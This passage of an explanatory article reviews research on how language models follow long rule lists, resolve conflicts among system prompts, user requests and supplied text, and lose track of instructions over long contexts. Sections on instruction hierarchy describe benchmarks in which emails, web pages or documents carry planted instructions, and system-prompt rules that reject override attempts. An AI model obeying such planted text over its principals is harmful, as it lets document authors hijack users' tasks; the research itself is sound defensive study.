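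Arize concludes that developers can now write much longer instructions, which is only partly justified. Including a word is about the easiest instruction to follow, because the word can go anywhere in the report and rarely interferes with another. Even so, a model that includes 99% of 5,000 words omits about 50. In Vasileva's test, GPT-5.5 was again the best model, but fewer than half of its answers met all the rules once there were seven. Those rules included puzzles such as writing sentences that correctly state their own length. The number of instructions a model can follow therefore depends on what they are.

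### Ten to 160 rules

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, measured whole-answer adherence with a more varied set of rules. Each of five models wrote short essays under 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules. Five rules were always present. They set a word-count range, the first word, the closing sentence and the number of paragraphs, and banned exclamation marks. The remaining rules required or banned particular words. The table shows the percentage of flawless answers, with 160 answers behind each figure:

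| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

With 120 or 160 rules, no model gave a single flawless answer.

This decline is steeper than a constant success rate per rule would produce. At a constant rate, going from 10 rules to 40 would have reduced Claude Sonnet 5's flawless answers to $0.938^4$, or 77%. The observed 24% implies that its success rate per rule fell from 99.4% to about 96.5%, even though the added rules only concern single words. One likely reason is that all the rules apply to one short essay. Every extra required word has to fit into the same word-count range and number of paragraphs, which makes the task harder.

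Eliav also varied the format and position of the rules. The same rules appeared as a Markdown list (text with simple symbols for headings and bullets), plain text, prose or a table. None of these formats prevented the collapse by 80 rules, and none was best for every model. Per-rule adherence with Markdown was usually within about two percentage points of that with plain text, though for Qwen 35B it was 4.8 points lower at 160 rules. Unusually, Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse with prose and tables. With 40 rules, its per-rule adherence was 18 points lower for prose than for plain text. Many of the failed answers contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's own check of the rules.

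Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user message made a larger difference than format in most models, but not always in the same direction. At 160 rules, the move raised per-rule adherence by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered adherence by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. A developer with a long list of rules would have to test both positions on the model in question. (Position has a different significance when the system prompt and the user disagree, because then it also affects which of them the model should obey.)

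### Measuring capacity with meaningless text

In all these tests, the instructions apply to the same text, so each one changes how hard the others are to follow, a problem Kutomanov set out to avoid. In a coding test by Harada and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length 97% of the time when this was its only style rule, but 2% of the time when it had five others to follow as well. One of the others required a license notice, and long lines in that notice may have caused many of the failures. If so, the drop is weak evidence of how many rules the model can handle.

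Kutomanov's solution is a task in which every instruction has its own part of the output:

1. Start with a vocabulary of 2,220 one-syllable English nouns, each a single token.
2. Choose some of these words, repeat each one the same number of times, shuffle them and break the result into lines of ten. The text has no meaning.
3. Write a list of rules such as "lake -> stone", which means that the model must replace every "lake" with "stone". No word appears in two rules, and the replacement words do not occur in the original text.
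4. Ask the model to rewrite the text with these replacements and no other changes.
5. Have a program produce the correct text and compare it with the model's answer line by line, so that a skipped word in one line does not make all later lines count as wrong.
6. Score every word that needed replacing as right or wrong, and record its position in the answer and the position of its rule in the list.

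In one small example, a 20-word text comes with two rules, "james -> hang" and "reign -> steal". The words "james" and "reign" each occur five times, so a single request yields ten results. The full experiment collected 642,430 results from 2,958 requests to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

The number of rules isn't the only thing that makes such a task hard. With eight rules and a text made up of eight different words, so that every word needed replacing, GPT-4o mini got about half the replacements right. With eight rules and 64 different words, it got nearly all of them right. Kutomanov separates these effects with a statistical model of the log-odds of a correct replacement:

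$$\log \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = VS(v,s) + P(p) + M(m) + R(r) + b$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the replacement is right. The first term depends on the length of the text, $v$, and the word's position in the answer, $s$. The middle terms depend on the share of distinct words that need replacing, $p$, the number of rules, $m$, and the rule's place in the list, $r$. The last term, $b$, accounts for differences in difficulty between requests.

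Each doubling of the number of rules lowers the log-odds of a correct replacement by 0.43, which multiplies the odds by 0.65. Twice as many rules would therefore reduce a 95% chance of being right (odds of 19 to 1) to 92.5% (about 12 to 1). A late position in the list lowers the odds further, but position has almost no effect within the first eight places.

Kutomanov sets the other difficulties to their lowest level and calculates how many rules would bring GPT-4o mini's share of correct replacements down to 95%. By this measure, the model's capacity is 37 to 38 rules, but it drops to 18 or 19 if every word in the text needs replacing.

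Even with a capacity of 38, the model may often break at least one of 38 rules. If each rule applied once and the model got each replacement right 95% of the time, only about 14% of its answers would be free of mistakes. Longer texts would also lower the figure. With 256 rules, the model lost the structure of the text in all nine attempts. The method isolates the effect of adding rules better than the earlier tests did, but replacing nouns in a meaningless text is very different from following a company's style guide. Kutomanov has also published a capacity for only one model.

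### Which instructions fail most

Counting and overall structure are common weak points. Anand and Chattaraj found that rules about format and length suffered most as the number of rules grew, while rules about particular words held up best. Their format results include the incompatible JSON rule, but Vasileva found a similar difference after screening for contradictions. As rules accumulated, adherence to structural rules fell about twice as fast, relative to its starting level, as adherence to rules about words and letters. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the 15 models:

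| Rule | Adherence when it is the only rule | Adherence across all set sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Write a bulleted list | 99% | 67% |
| Include certain words | 98% | 80% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Avoid a certain word | 98% | 90% |

A model can include a required word at any point, but it has to keep track of sentences until the end. Vasileva's programs also give partial credit, so an answer with 48 words instead of 50 fails but scores 0.96. For a rule that limits the length of every word, the average partial score was 50 percentage points above the share of answers that passed. Vasileva interprets such gaps as evidence that models understand a rule but can't follow it throughout the answer. This may be true, but most words in ordinary English have eight letters or fewer, so an answer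 could get a high partial score even if the model ignored the rule.

Targets that depend on the whole text are difficult even for models that follow rules about individual words well. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) tested seven models on writing rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided banned keywords more than 99% of the time. But when required to score within a set range on the Flesch reading-ease scale, which is based on sentence and word length, they succeeded only 54% and 60% of the time. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 77% of the time, perhaps because its usual style already falls within the range.

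Models generally follow bans, partly because they would not have used most of the banned words anyway, as with the shop's rule against prices. Bans on things they would otherwise write are harder to follow. When Vasileva told models to avoid a fairly common letter, they succeeded only 47% of the time, even when this was the only rule. Most violations came in the first fifth of the answer, so the models were not gradually forgetting the rule.

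The order of instructions matters little in short lists. In lists of up to twelve rules, Vasileva found almost no relationship between a rule's position and how often it was followed, which agrees with Kutomanov's finding about the first eight positions. In IFScale, errors were clearly more common in the last third of the list than in the first third when the list had around 150 to 200 required words. Above 300, the difference shrank because models were dropping words from all parts of the list. Earlier experiments that Kutomanov reviews found that GPT-4 favored words near the start of a list and Llama 3 8B favored words near the end, so putting the most important rule first is not always best.

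Rules and the task itself can also interfere with each other. Kutomanov describes a 2026 study by Mittal that combined IFEval's format rules with tasks ranging from simple questions to chains of arithmetic problems. The harder tasks reduced adherence by 2–21%. Adherence fell most, by up to 50%, for rules that apply at the end of the answer, such as a required closing phrase, and hardly fell for bans. This may be partly because, by the time a model reaches the end, it has written a lot of text that makes other endings likely. The rules could also make models worse at the task. One model's accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 93% to 27% when it also had to follow a format rule. In the coding test by Harada and colleagues, however, the share of programs that worked stayed fairly stable as the number of style rules grew.

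### Retries and rewritten prompts

Asking a model several times and keeping an answer that passes helps less than it would if failures were random. With random failures, a model that succeeds 20% of the time would produce at least one flawless answer in five attempts 67% of the time, since $1 - 0.8^5 = 0.67$. When Vasileva tested three models, five attempts raised whole-answer adherence by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, compared with the 51 to 54 that independent attempts would have given. The models evidently tended to fail on the same prompts each time. Asking a model to check and revise its own answer added 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and nothing for Claude Opus 4.7. Asking it to plan first made no consistent difference.

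Rewriting the prompt can help weaker models. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 group the rules, merge overlapping ones and state which take priority when they conflict. With 8 to 20 rules, this raised per-rule adherence by 11 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but had no reliable effect for Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself. In Mittal's study, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often brought adherence back to 90–100%.

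### Instructions from real applications

Real prompts are longer and less tidy than those in most of these tests. *AGENTIF* (2025) uses instructions for agents, systems in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks. Each instruction averages 1,723 words and about 12 requirements, some of which apply only under certain conditions. According to Kutomanov, even the best model tested fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions.

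Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026), in *The Instruction Gap*, gave 13 models 600 business queries with supplied documents and detailed rules on scope, format, tone and procedure. GPT-5 broke the rules 660 times and Gemini 2.0 Flash 1,330 times, or about 1.1 and 2.2 times per query. Answering correctly and following the rules were partly separate abilities. GPT-4.1 mini answered 86% of the queries correctly, almost as many as GPT-5's 88%, but broke the rules 1,077 times. Claude Sonnet 4 was both the judge and one of the tested models, so its own third-best result of 731 violations deserves some caution.

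Scores on expert-written tests are higher but still well short of perfect. AdvancedIF, which Kutomanov also reviews, consists of 1,645 conversations with up to 20 criteria each, and an answer counts only if it meets them all. GPT-5 passed 77.9%, as scored by a model judge that agreed only moderately with experts. Some conversations require a model to retain instructions over many turns, which is a further source of failure. Scores also fell when researchers rephrased IFEval's tasks in several ways and gave credit only if a model succeeded with every version. GPT-5's score dropped by 18% and the least robust model's by 62%.

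## When system instructions, user requests and supplied text disagree

Sometimes a correct answer has to ignore part of the prompt. Suppose the clerk adds "please answer in English" to the question about Marsh's desk. The shop's rule requires French, so the model can't obey both. If the same words came at the end of Marsh's letter, the model should tell the clerk, in French, that Marsh wants a reply in English. The supplied text can also contradict what the model learned in training. For example, Marsh might write that EU law gives her 30 days to return an online purchase, while the model learned that she has 14.

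Adherence to a single instruction means little in such cases unless it is clear which side should have won.

### The intended order of priority

OpenAI ranks instructions by where they come from. From highest to lowest, the levels are:

1. Root: fixed rules in the *Model Spec* that nothing in a prompt can override
2. System: OpenAI's other binding rules, including its system messages
3. Developer: instructions from the company that built the application
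4. User: requests from the person using it
5. Guideline: defaults that can give way to context
6. No authority: tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages

The model should collect every instruction that might apply, then drop any that conflicts with the wording or intent of a higher-level one or that a later message at the same level replaces. The shop's rules are in a developer message, so the rule about French outranks the clerk's request for English. If the clerk asks for one sentence and then changes this to three, the model should follow the later request. A request can also override a guideline without mentioning it. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the default against swearing.

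According to OpenAI, the model should usually ignore an instruction that another overrides, without comment, but should be open about an instruction it cannot carry out. The clerk might therefore get a French answer with no explanation, and could not tell whether the model had correctly ignored the request for English or missed it.

### Training models to respect the order

Researchers call such a ranking an instruction hierarchy, and models have to learn it in training. To build training data for this, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 1,850 real system prompts from two websites where people share custom assistants. For each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about five user messages that fit the rules and five that conflicted with them, and GPT-4o wrote the answers.

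The first stage was ordinary instruction tuning on these answers and other conversations. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same message and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In about 10,000 of the pairs, the better answer came from GPT-4o and the worse one from a small model whose answers often broke the rules.

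To test the result, Mu and colleagues set aside 14 system prompts. One of them described an assistant that writes sales emails and refuses other topics. A user asked it to email Apple's chief executive for help with canceling a subscription. GPT-4o kept to the rule and declined, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email. There were 239 handwritten cases like this and 504 in which earlier examples of unrelated tasks might draw the model away from its role. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed:

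| Model | Handwritten cases | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 83.3 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.3 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.4 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.9 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first stage only | 50.6 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both stages | 66.9 | 81.0 |

Training on good examples alone barely improved results on the handwritten cases and made the model much easier to distract. Adding the pairs raised both scores above those of GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained with its own hierarchy methods. But part of the gain may be specific to this test, because the training and test prompts came from the same websites, and GPT-4o both wrote the preferred answers and judged the results. The handwritten cases include some without any conflict, and about half of them add a list of banned words, so they measure how well the model follows ordinary instructions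 as well as which instructions it prioritizes.

### Does the system prompt carry authority?

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, separated which instruction a model prioritizes from whether it can follow each one. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions that a program can check, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose. They tested each instruction alone, then put one in the system prompt and the other in the user message. All eight models followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When there was one, they followed the system prompt in 10% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. These averages include some user messages with adversarial wording, which reduced the rate to almost zero for two Llama models.

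A further control put both instructions in the user message. If a model gives the system prompt more authority, it should follow an instruction more often there than in the user message. Gemma 4 31B followed the instruction 45 percentage points more often when it was in the system prompt, while Llama 3.1 8B followed it 29 points less often. Gemma 3 27B showed almost no difference, probably because its software adds the system prompt to the user's message.

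An instruction that the model doesn't follow may still reach its internal state. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe of that state just before the first word of the answer predicted with 97% accuracy which instruction the model would follow. Predictions from the type of conflict and the wording alone were 80% accurate. Balp-Straffon and colleagues then added a fixed vector to the internal state while the model was writing, which raised the share of answers that followed the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The model could hardly have followed the system prompt more often if it had lost that instruction. But the intervention covered only four pairs of instructions in one model, and it had almost no effect in two of the eight arrangements.

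More recent models did better in a broader test. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations for the security company HiddenLayer. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of conflicts with the user, compared with 96.6% success in similar cases without a conflict. Compliance was highest for limits on topics and opinions, at 93.8%. The models obeyed a ban on using any tools only 53.2% of the time, but they obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time.

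Adding instructions to the system prompt to reject attempts to override a rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. The score fell to 85.0% when the prompt also specified the exact wording of the refusal, but an answer then had to include that wording as well as follow the rule. Some of the answers that failed may have correctly refused in different words.

*Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested the same conflicts in six languages and found that the language of the instructions also affects which one the model follows. Results from English prompts may therefore not hold when the system instructions, user request and supplied text are in different languages.

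### Text that only looks like an instruction

McCauley and colleagues also tested conflicts between a user's request and instructions in text that a tool returned, such as an email or a web page. The table compares some of their models on both tests. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the higher-ranking instruction won:

| Model | System prompt against user | User against text from a tool |
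|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| GLM 5 | 86.3 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

Grok 4.20 followed the system prompt but still often followed instructions in documents. Overall, models succeeded at protecting information 80.3% of the time, but at keeping the form of the answer only 49.8% of the time. Supplied text might therefore change the language of an answer even when it doesn't make the model disclose anything.

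A model could also have passed many of these tests by refusing to work, but few seem to have done so. In a sample of 10,000 successful cases, 79% of the answers fully completed the user's task and another 17% largely did. A detailed warning in the system prompt about untrusted text raised average success from 63.4% to 76.2%. The benefit varied greatly between models. Grok 4.20 improved from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite improved only from 31.6% to 35.2%.

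Most documents contain no hostile instructions, but many contain harmless leftover ones, such as an editor's "revise this paragraph" or a form's "output as JSON". *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a test that uses such instructions. Each case has one main task, such as translating or extracting information, and a text containing three stray instructions. An answer passes only if it does the task, keeps the right format and follows none of the stray instructions. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the test cases, people checked the scoring criteria, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

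Larger Qwen3 models did worse. With reasoning turned off, the average pass rate fell from 66.0% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 37.6% for the largest (235 billion). The drop looks larger because a response had to meet all five criteria to pass. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, these pass rates would correspond to about 92% and 82% success on each one. The largest model is still clearly worse at a task where it should be better. Other companies' leading models generally did better, though none was fully reliable, so the result does not mean that more capable models are always more distractible.

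Turning on reasoning lowered the scores of Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters that use all their parameters for every token. It raised the scores of the three models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Those three include the largest model, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of size and design.

Su and colleagues suggest that large models read too much into a text, treating one part as the real content and another as a request. As evidence, they compared the perplexity of good and distracted answers. Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text of $N$ tokens:

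$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

The distracted answers had 2.24 times the perplexity of the good ones for the smallest model, but only 1.30 times for the 32-billion-parameter model. Part of this change arises because larger models assign lower perplexity to almost all text. If the logarithms of both perplexities had shrunk by the same proportion, the ratio would still have fallen to about 1.7. The distracted answers also all came from the largest Qwen3 model, and the larger models tested may assign them higher probability simply because they write in a similar way.

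More training can reduce the problem. Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,000 examples using reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each criterion it met. Its pass rate rose from 54.0% to 66.0% when the task and text were in one message, and from 60.0% to 75.5% when the task was in the system prompt. Its scores on ordinary instructions did not fall. But the training examples came from the same process as the test, so it is less certain that the model would ignore other kinds of stray remark.

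A request that the model should not follow may still belong in the answer. For example, a translation of Marsh's letter should include her request for a reply in English. Some supplied text does have authority. McCauley and colleagues give the example of a system prompt that instructs the model to follow the decisions of an authenticated permission checker. The checker's decisions have authority because of that instruction. A document does not gain authority just because its text is presented as such a decision.

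### Supplied facts against learned facts

A ranking of authority cannot determine whether Marsh has 14 or 30 days to return the desk. The model should report 30 days if the clerk asks what Marsh believes, but set that claim aside or point out the error if the clerk asks how long the law gives her. The letter could also be right about something that changed after the model's training, in which case the model should rely on the letter instead of what it learned.

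Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, developed two measures of how far supplied text changes an answer. The persuasion score $\psi$ belongs to a particular context $c$, placed before a question $q$:

$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c, q)\, \log_2 \frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

The sum runs over all possible answers $a$, and $p(a \mid q)$ is an answer's average probability over all the contexts that might come before the question. A score of 0 means that the context leaves this average unchanged. The susceptibility score $\chi$ belongs to the person, place or thing in the question, and is the average persuasion score over all contexts:

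$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\, \psi(c, q)$$

This average is exactly the mutual information between the context and the answer for a given question. (Du and colleagues use natural logarithms. Base 2 gives the result in bits.)

Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, give the example of a prompt that states that the official language of Brazil is French and then asks what the official language of Brazil is. Suppose a model gives these invented probabilities:

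| Context | Portuguese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| "The official language of Brazil is French" | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| "The official language of Brazil is Spanish" | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

If the two false statements are the only possible contexts and are equally likely, their persuasion scores are 0.28 and 0.30 bits, and Brazil's susceptibility is 0.29 bits. Portuguese is the most probable answer in every row, so a test that recorded only the most probable answer would show no effect.

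The two persuasion scores are almost the same although the contexts favor different answers. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose a targeted persuasion score, which measures movement toward a chosen answer:

$$\text{targeted score} = W(p_{\text{without}}, \sigma) - W(p_{\text{with}}, \sigma)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the target, for example a probability of 1 for French, and $p_{\text{without}}$ and $p_{\text{with}}$ are the model's answer probabilities without and with the context. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved that turns one distribution into the other. In the simplest version, every other answer is at distance 1 from the target. The score then equals the increase in the target's probability, so it lies between −1 and 1. The statement about French scores 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38 toward French, and the one about Spanish scores 0.

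Other cost functions can account for how close two answers are. Suppose a review moves a model's rating of a film from 4 to 7 on a scale from 0 to 9, and the target is 9. The distance to the target falls from 5/9 to 2/9, so the score is the difference, 0.33. The simplest version would give 0 because the model never answers 9.

Nguyen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 500 questions about official languages, each preceded by a false statement. Targeted scores were generally higher when the model's answer changed to match the statement. But some statements scored high even though the answer did not match, because they made the false answer much more probable without making it the most likely one.

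A model's answers about familiar subjects tend to be harder to change with supplied text. Du and colleagues tested 122 types of question with real names and names that GPT-4 invented. For a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, answers about real names were significantly less susceptible to the supplied text in 73 of the 122 types when the question was open, and in 61 when it called for yes or no. Susceptibility correlated only weakly (−0.23) with how often a name and its answer occurred together in the training data. Supplied text was almost always more persuasive when it mentioned the subject of the question. Adding "definitely" made the text more persuasive mainly for yes/no questions. The Pythia models are fairly small and have no instruction tuning, so current assistants may respond differently to such wording.

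Neither measure shows whether a model should have changed its answer. A high score is desirable if the context corrects an outdated fact, or if the user writes "pretend that Brazil's official language is French".

### What a label can change

The same statement can have very different effects depending on the word in front of it. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, took 500 difficult multiple-choice questions, chose a wrong option for each, and put a statement that it was the answer before the question. Only the label on the statement changed. The table shows how often the models gave that wrong option:

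| Model | "Instruction:" | No label | "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6% | 72.4% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 44.6% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.2% | 61.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.4% | 73.4% | 32.0% |

GPT-5.5 answered 85.4% of the questions correctly without the statement. If its errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong options, it would have chosen any particular one about 1.6% of the time. The statement therefore had some influence even under "Example:".

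These figures do not show that the models accepted the supplied claims as true. "Instruction: The answer is (B)" could reasonably mean that the user wants the model to answer B. "Example: The answer is (B)" looks like a sample of the required format, and a model that treats it that way is right to ignore its content. The "Reference:" label better tests whether a model accepts a false claim as information, and GPT-5.5 gave the wrong option 80.2% of the time under that label.

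When Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to answer from the reference above, the label still had much of its effect. The model gave the wrong option 99.6% of the time when the statement was labeled "Reference:" and 26.8% of the time when it was labeled "Example:". Putting a statement labeled "Reference:" inside an example reduced how often the model adopted it from 82.6% to 28.2%, so the model was responding to more than one word. It adopted almost none of the false answers on arithmetic problems, where it had to work out the result itself.

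## How influence fades with position, length and conversation

Suppose the clerk at the furniture shop handles forty more letters in the same conversation. The shop's three rules stay at the start of the prompt, but each new letter and answer puts more text between the rules and the next answer. The rules may have less and less effect, even if everything fits in the context window.

### Dilution

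A position's attention weights add up to 1, so the more tokens there are, the less weight each one gets on average. If a model spread its attention evenly, a prompt of $P$ tokens followed by $t$ more would get a share of

$$\frac{P}{P+t}$$

A 500-token prompt would get 50% of the attention after 500 more tokens and 10% after 4,500. Researchers call this loss dilution.

Trained models spread their attention unevenly. They turn the match score $s_j$ between a query and a key into a weight with the formula $a_j = e^{s_j} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$, so a moderate difference in score makes a large difference in weight. Among 10,000 tokens with equal scores, one extra token that scores 9 points higher gets 45% of the attention. A head that responds to dates could therefore still find "before the 20th" in Marsh's letter thousands of tokens later. Other heads attend mostly to recent tokens, which makes older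 text fade faster than dilution alone would. Many models also give a lot of weight to the first token of the text, whatever it is. This token acts as an attention sink, taking up weight but adding little information.

### Two prompts before the same text

Attention weights are a poor measure of influence, so Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how long a prompt affects the model's hidden states, the vectors at each position after each layer. Xiang put the same Wikipedia passage after two different prompts, so any difference between the hidden states had to come from the prompts. If the model had written its own output after each prompt, the difference might only have reflected the different outputs.

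The main experiment used 100 pairs of prompts of each of four kinds, with eight passages for each pair. The difference after $t$ tokens shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$. Even attention would eventually give $\alpha = 1$, which means that ten times as much text leaves a tenth of the difference. The table shows the results for a late layer of Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, before and after training:

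| Difference between the prompts | $\alpha$ before training | $\alpha$ after training | Left after ten times as much text (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.37 | 0.69 | 20% |
| Paraphrase | 0.37 | 0.59 | 26% |
| English or French | 0.33 | 0.65 | 22% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.35 | 0.70 | 20% |

The difference between two unrelated sentences is larger than the difference between two versions of one sentence, but it fades at about the same rate. In the other trained models, which had up to 1.5 billion parameters, $\alpha$ was also mostly between 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first few layers. These figures slightly overstate the loss because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged over the eight passages. Without this cancellation, the exponents for the later layers of Pythia-160M fall from 0.58–0.67 to 0.52–0.57.

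Training made the model forget its prompt faster. Xiang suggests that a trained model finds more useful material in recent text, which then displaces the prompt. When the passages were Wikipedia sentences in random order, the later layers of trained models forgot more slowly, while untrained models showed no change. This result fits the explanation but does not test it directly.

### Direct and relayed influence

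A later position can draw on the prompt directly, by attending to it, or indirectly, by attending to text in between whose vectors already contain information about the prompt. Xiang calls the indirect route relay. Suppose one prompt says that it rained in Paris, another says that it snowed, and the same passage follows both. If the passage mentions a street, the vector at "street" might contain something about rain or snow, and positions far from the prompt could pick it up from there.

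Relay can't occur in the first layer, because the passage's vectors are still the same in both cases. In the deeper layers of untrained Pythia-160M, relay made up 73–97% of the difference that remained late in the passage, and the relayed part hardly faded. Training weakened relay within roughly the first billion tokens. By the end of training, its share was 41–56%. This split is less reliable in a trained model because the direct and relayed parts partly cancel.

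To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang raised the scores of the prompt's tokens as the text grew, by enough to offset the dilution that even attention would cause. In trained Pythia-160M, this lowered $\alpha$ from 0.56–0.98 to 0.11–0.29, depending on the layer. It also made the model 16% worse at predicting the passages, as measured by perplexity. As a control, Xiang boosted the opening of the passage instead of the prompt. This slowed the fading much less, so damage to the model does not explain the result.

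### What the theorem guarantees

Xiang also proved a limit on how large the difference can be. For prompts of up to $P$ tokens and a model with $L$ layers,

$$\text{difference} \le C \cdot \frac{P\,(L + \ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

where $C$ depends on the model but not on $P$ or $t$. The division by $t$ reflects dilution, and the logarithm reflects relay, which has another chance to pass the prompt's influence along in every layer after the first. For large $t$ the denominator grows faster, so the difference must eventually approach zero. The proof assumes that the hidden states do not get too close to zero, which Xiang checked on sample texts.

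The theorem says almost nothing about trained models at practical lengths. It relies on a limit for the prompt's share of attention. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest match scores at a position, no token can get more than $e^\Delta$ times an even share, so the prompt's share is at most

$$\frac{P\,e^\Delta}{P+t}$$

In untrained Pythia-160M, $\Delta$ is typically about 2 and $e^\Delta$ about 7. After training, $\Delta$ is 17 or 18 in the early layers and far larger in the deep ones. With $\Delta = 17$ and a 26-token prompt (about the average length in the experiment), the formula would allow the prompt to take all the attention until the text exceeded 600 million tokens. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor contradicts the exponents measured in trained models.

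### Influence that survives in the text

A prompt can keep affecting the output after its trace in the hidden states has faded, because the model's earlier output is also part of its input. Xiang had two models write freely from different prompts and trained a simple classifier to identify the prompt from a short stretch of the output. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer distinguish prompts that differed in a detail, in genre or only by paraphrase. It could still identify the prompt's language 81% of the time for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160M, where guessing would give 50%.

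In the experiment with identical passages, the difference between an English and a French prompt faded about as fast as a one-word difference. The language therefore probably persisted through the text already written, just as the shop's rule about French affects the end of an answer through its first words. Between 4 and 11 of every 32 outputs from Qwen switched language at some point, so the process is not completely stable. This part of the study is small, with only three scenes.

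The shop's rule against prices probably benefits less from this process, because an answer without prices looks much the same with or without the rule.

### More attention to the instruction

Xiang then tried boosting attention to a system prompt with the instruction to answer only in French. The boost multiplied the prompt's attention weights, before rescaling, by the square root of the total text length divided by the prompt length. If attention were spread evenly over a 5,000-token text, this would raise a 500-token prompt's share from 10% to 26%. In tests on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, the boost raised the share of 2,048-token answers that were entirely in French from 31% to 94%.

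The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote 84% of its answers entirely in French without a boost, and boosting attention to the instruction raised this to between 94% and 100%. A constant boost worked as well as one with the same average strength that grew with the text. The improvement therefore came from more attention to the instruction in general, so the test does not show that dilution caused the original failures.

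As a side effect, boosts raised the share of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers that discussed the instruction itself in their second half, from 19% to between 56% and 69%. The test forced the models to keep writing after the story had ended, so much of this was filler. In ordinary eight-turn conversations, late answers did not discuss the instruction more than usual. Boosts seemed to keep more of these conversations in French, but with 32 conversations per condition, the differences could be due to chance.

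The study used only models that are small by current standards, and it measured hidden states in models without instruction tuning. Models trained on long conversations may retain their system prompts better.

A larger model can also follow instructions less closely as a single answer gets longer. Kutomanov describes LongGenBench, a test that sets requirements for particular places in a text of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. Adherence noticeably declined after about 4,000 tokens. Qwen2-72B met only 24% of these requirements in 16,000-token texts.

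### Short conversations

According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They suggested fading attention as one cause. Many later tests also found a decline, but these tests often added instructions during the conversation.

Multi-IF, another 2024 test that Kutomanov reviews, extends IFEval's prompts to three turns and adds an instruction at the second and third. All 14 models got worse with every turn, and o1-preview's score fell from 87.7% to 70.7%. In *MMMT-IF* (2024), models answer questions about images over up to 20 turns while rules about the form of the answer accumulate. The average share of rules they followed fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth, while people followed 94%. But up to six rules applied by then, and models follow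 rules less reliably when there are more of them, even within a single prompt.

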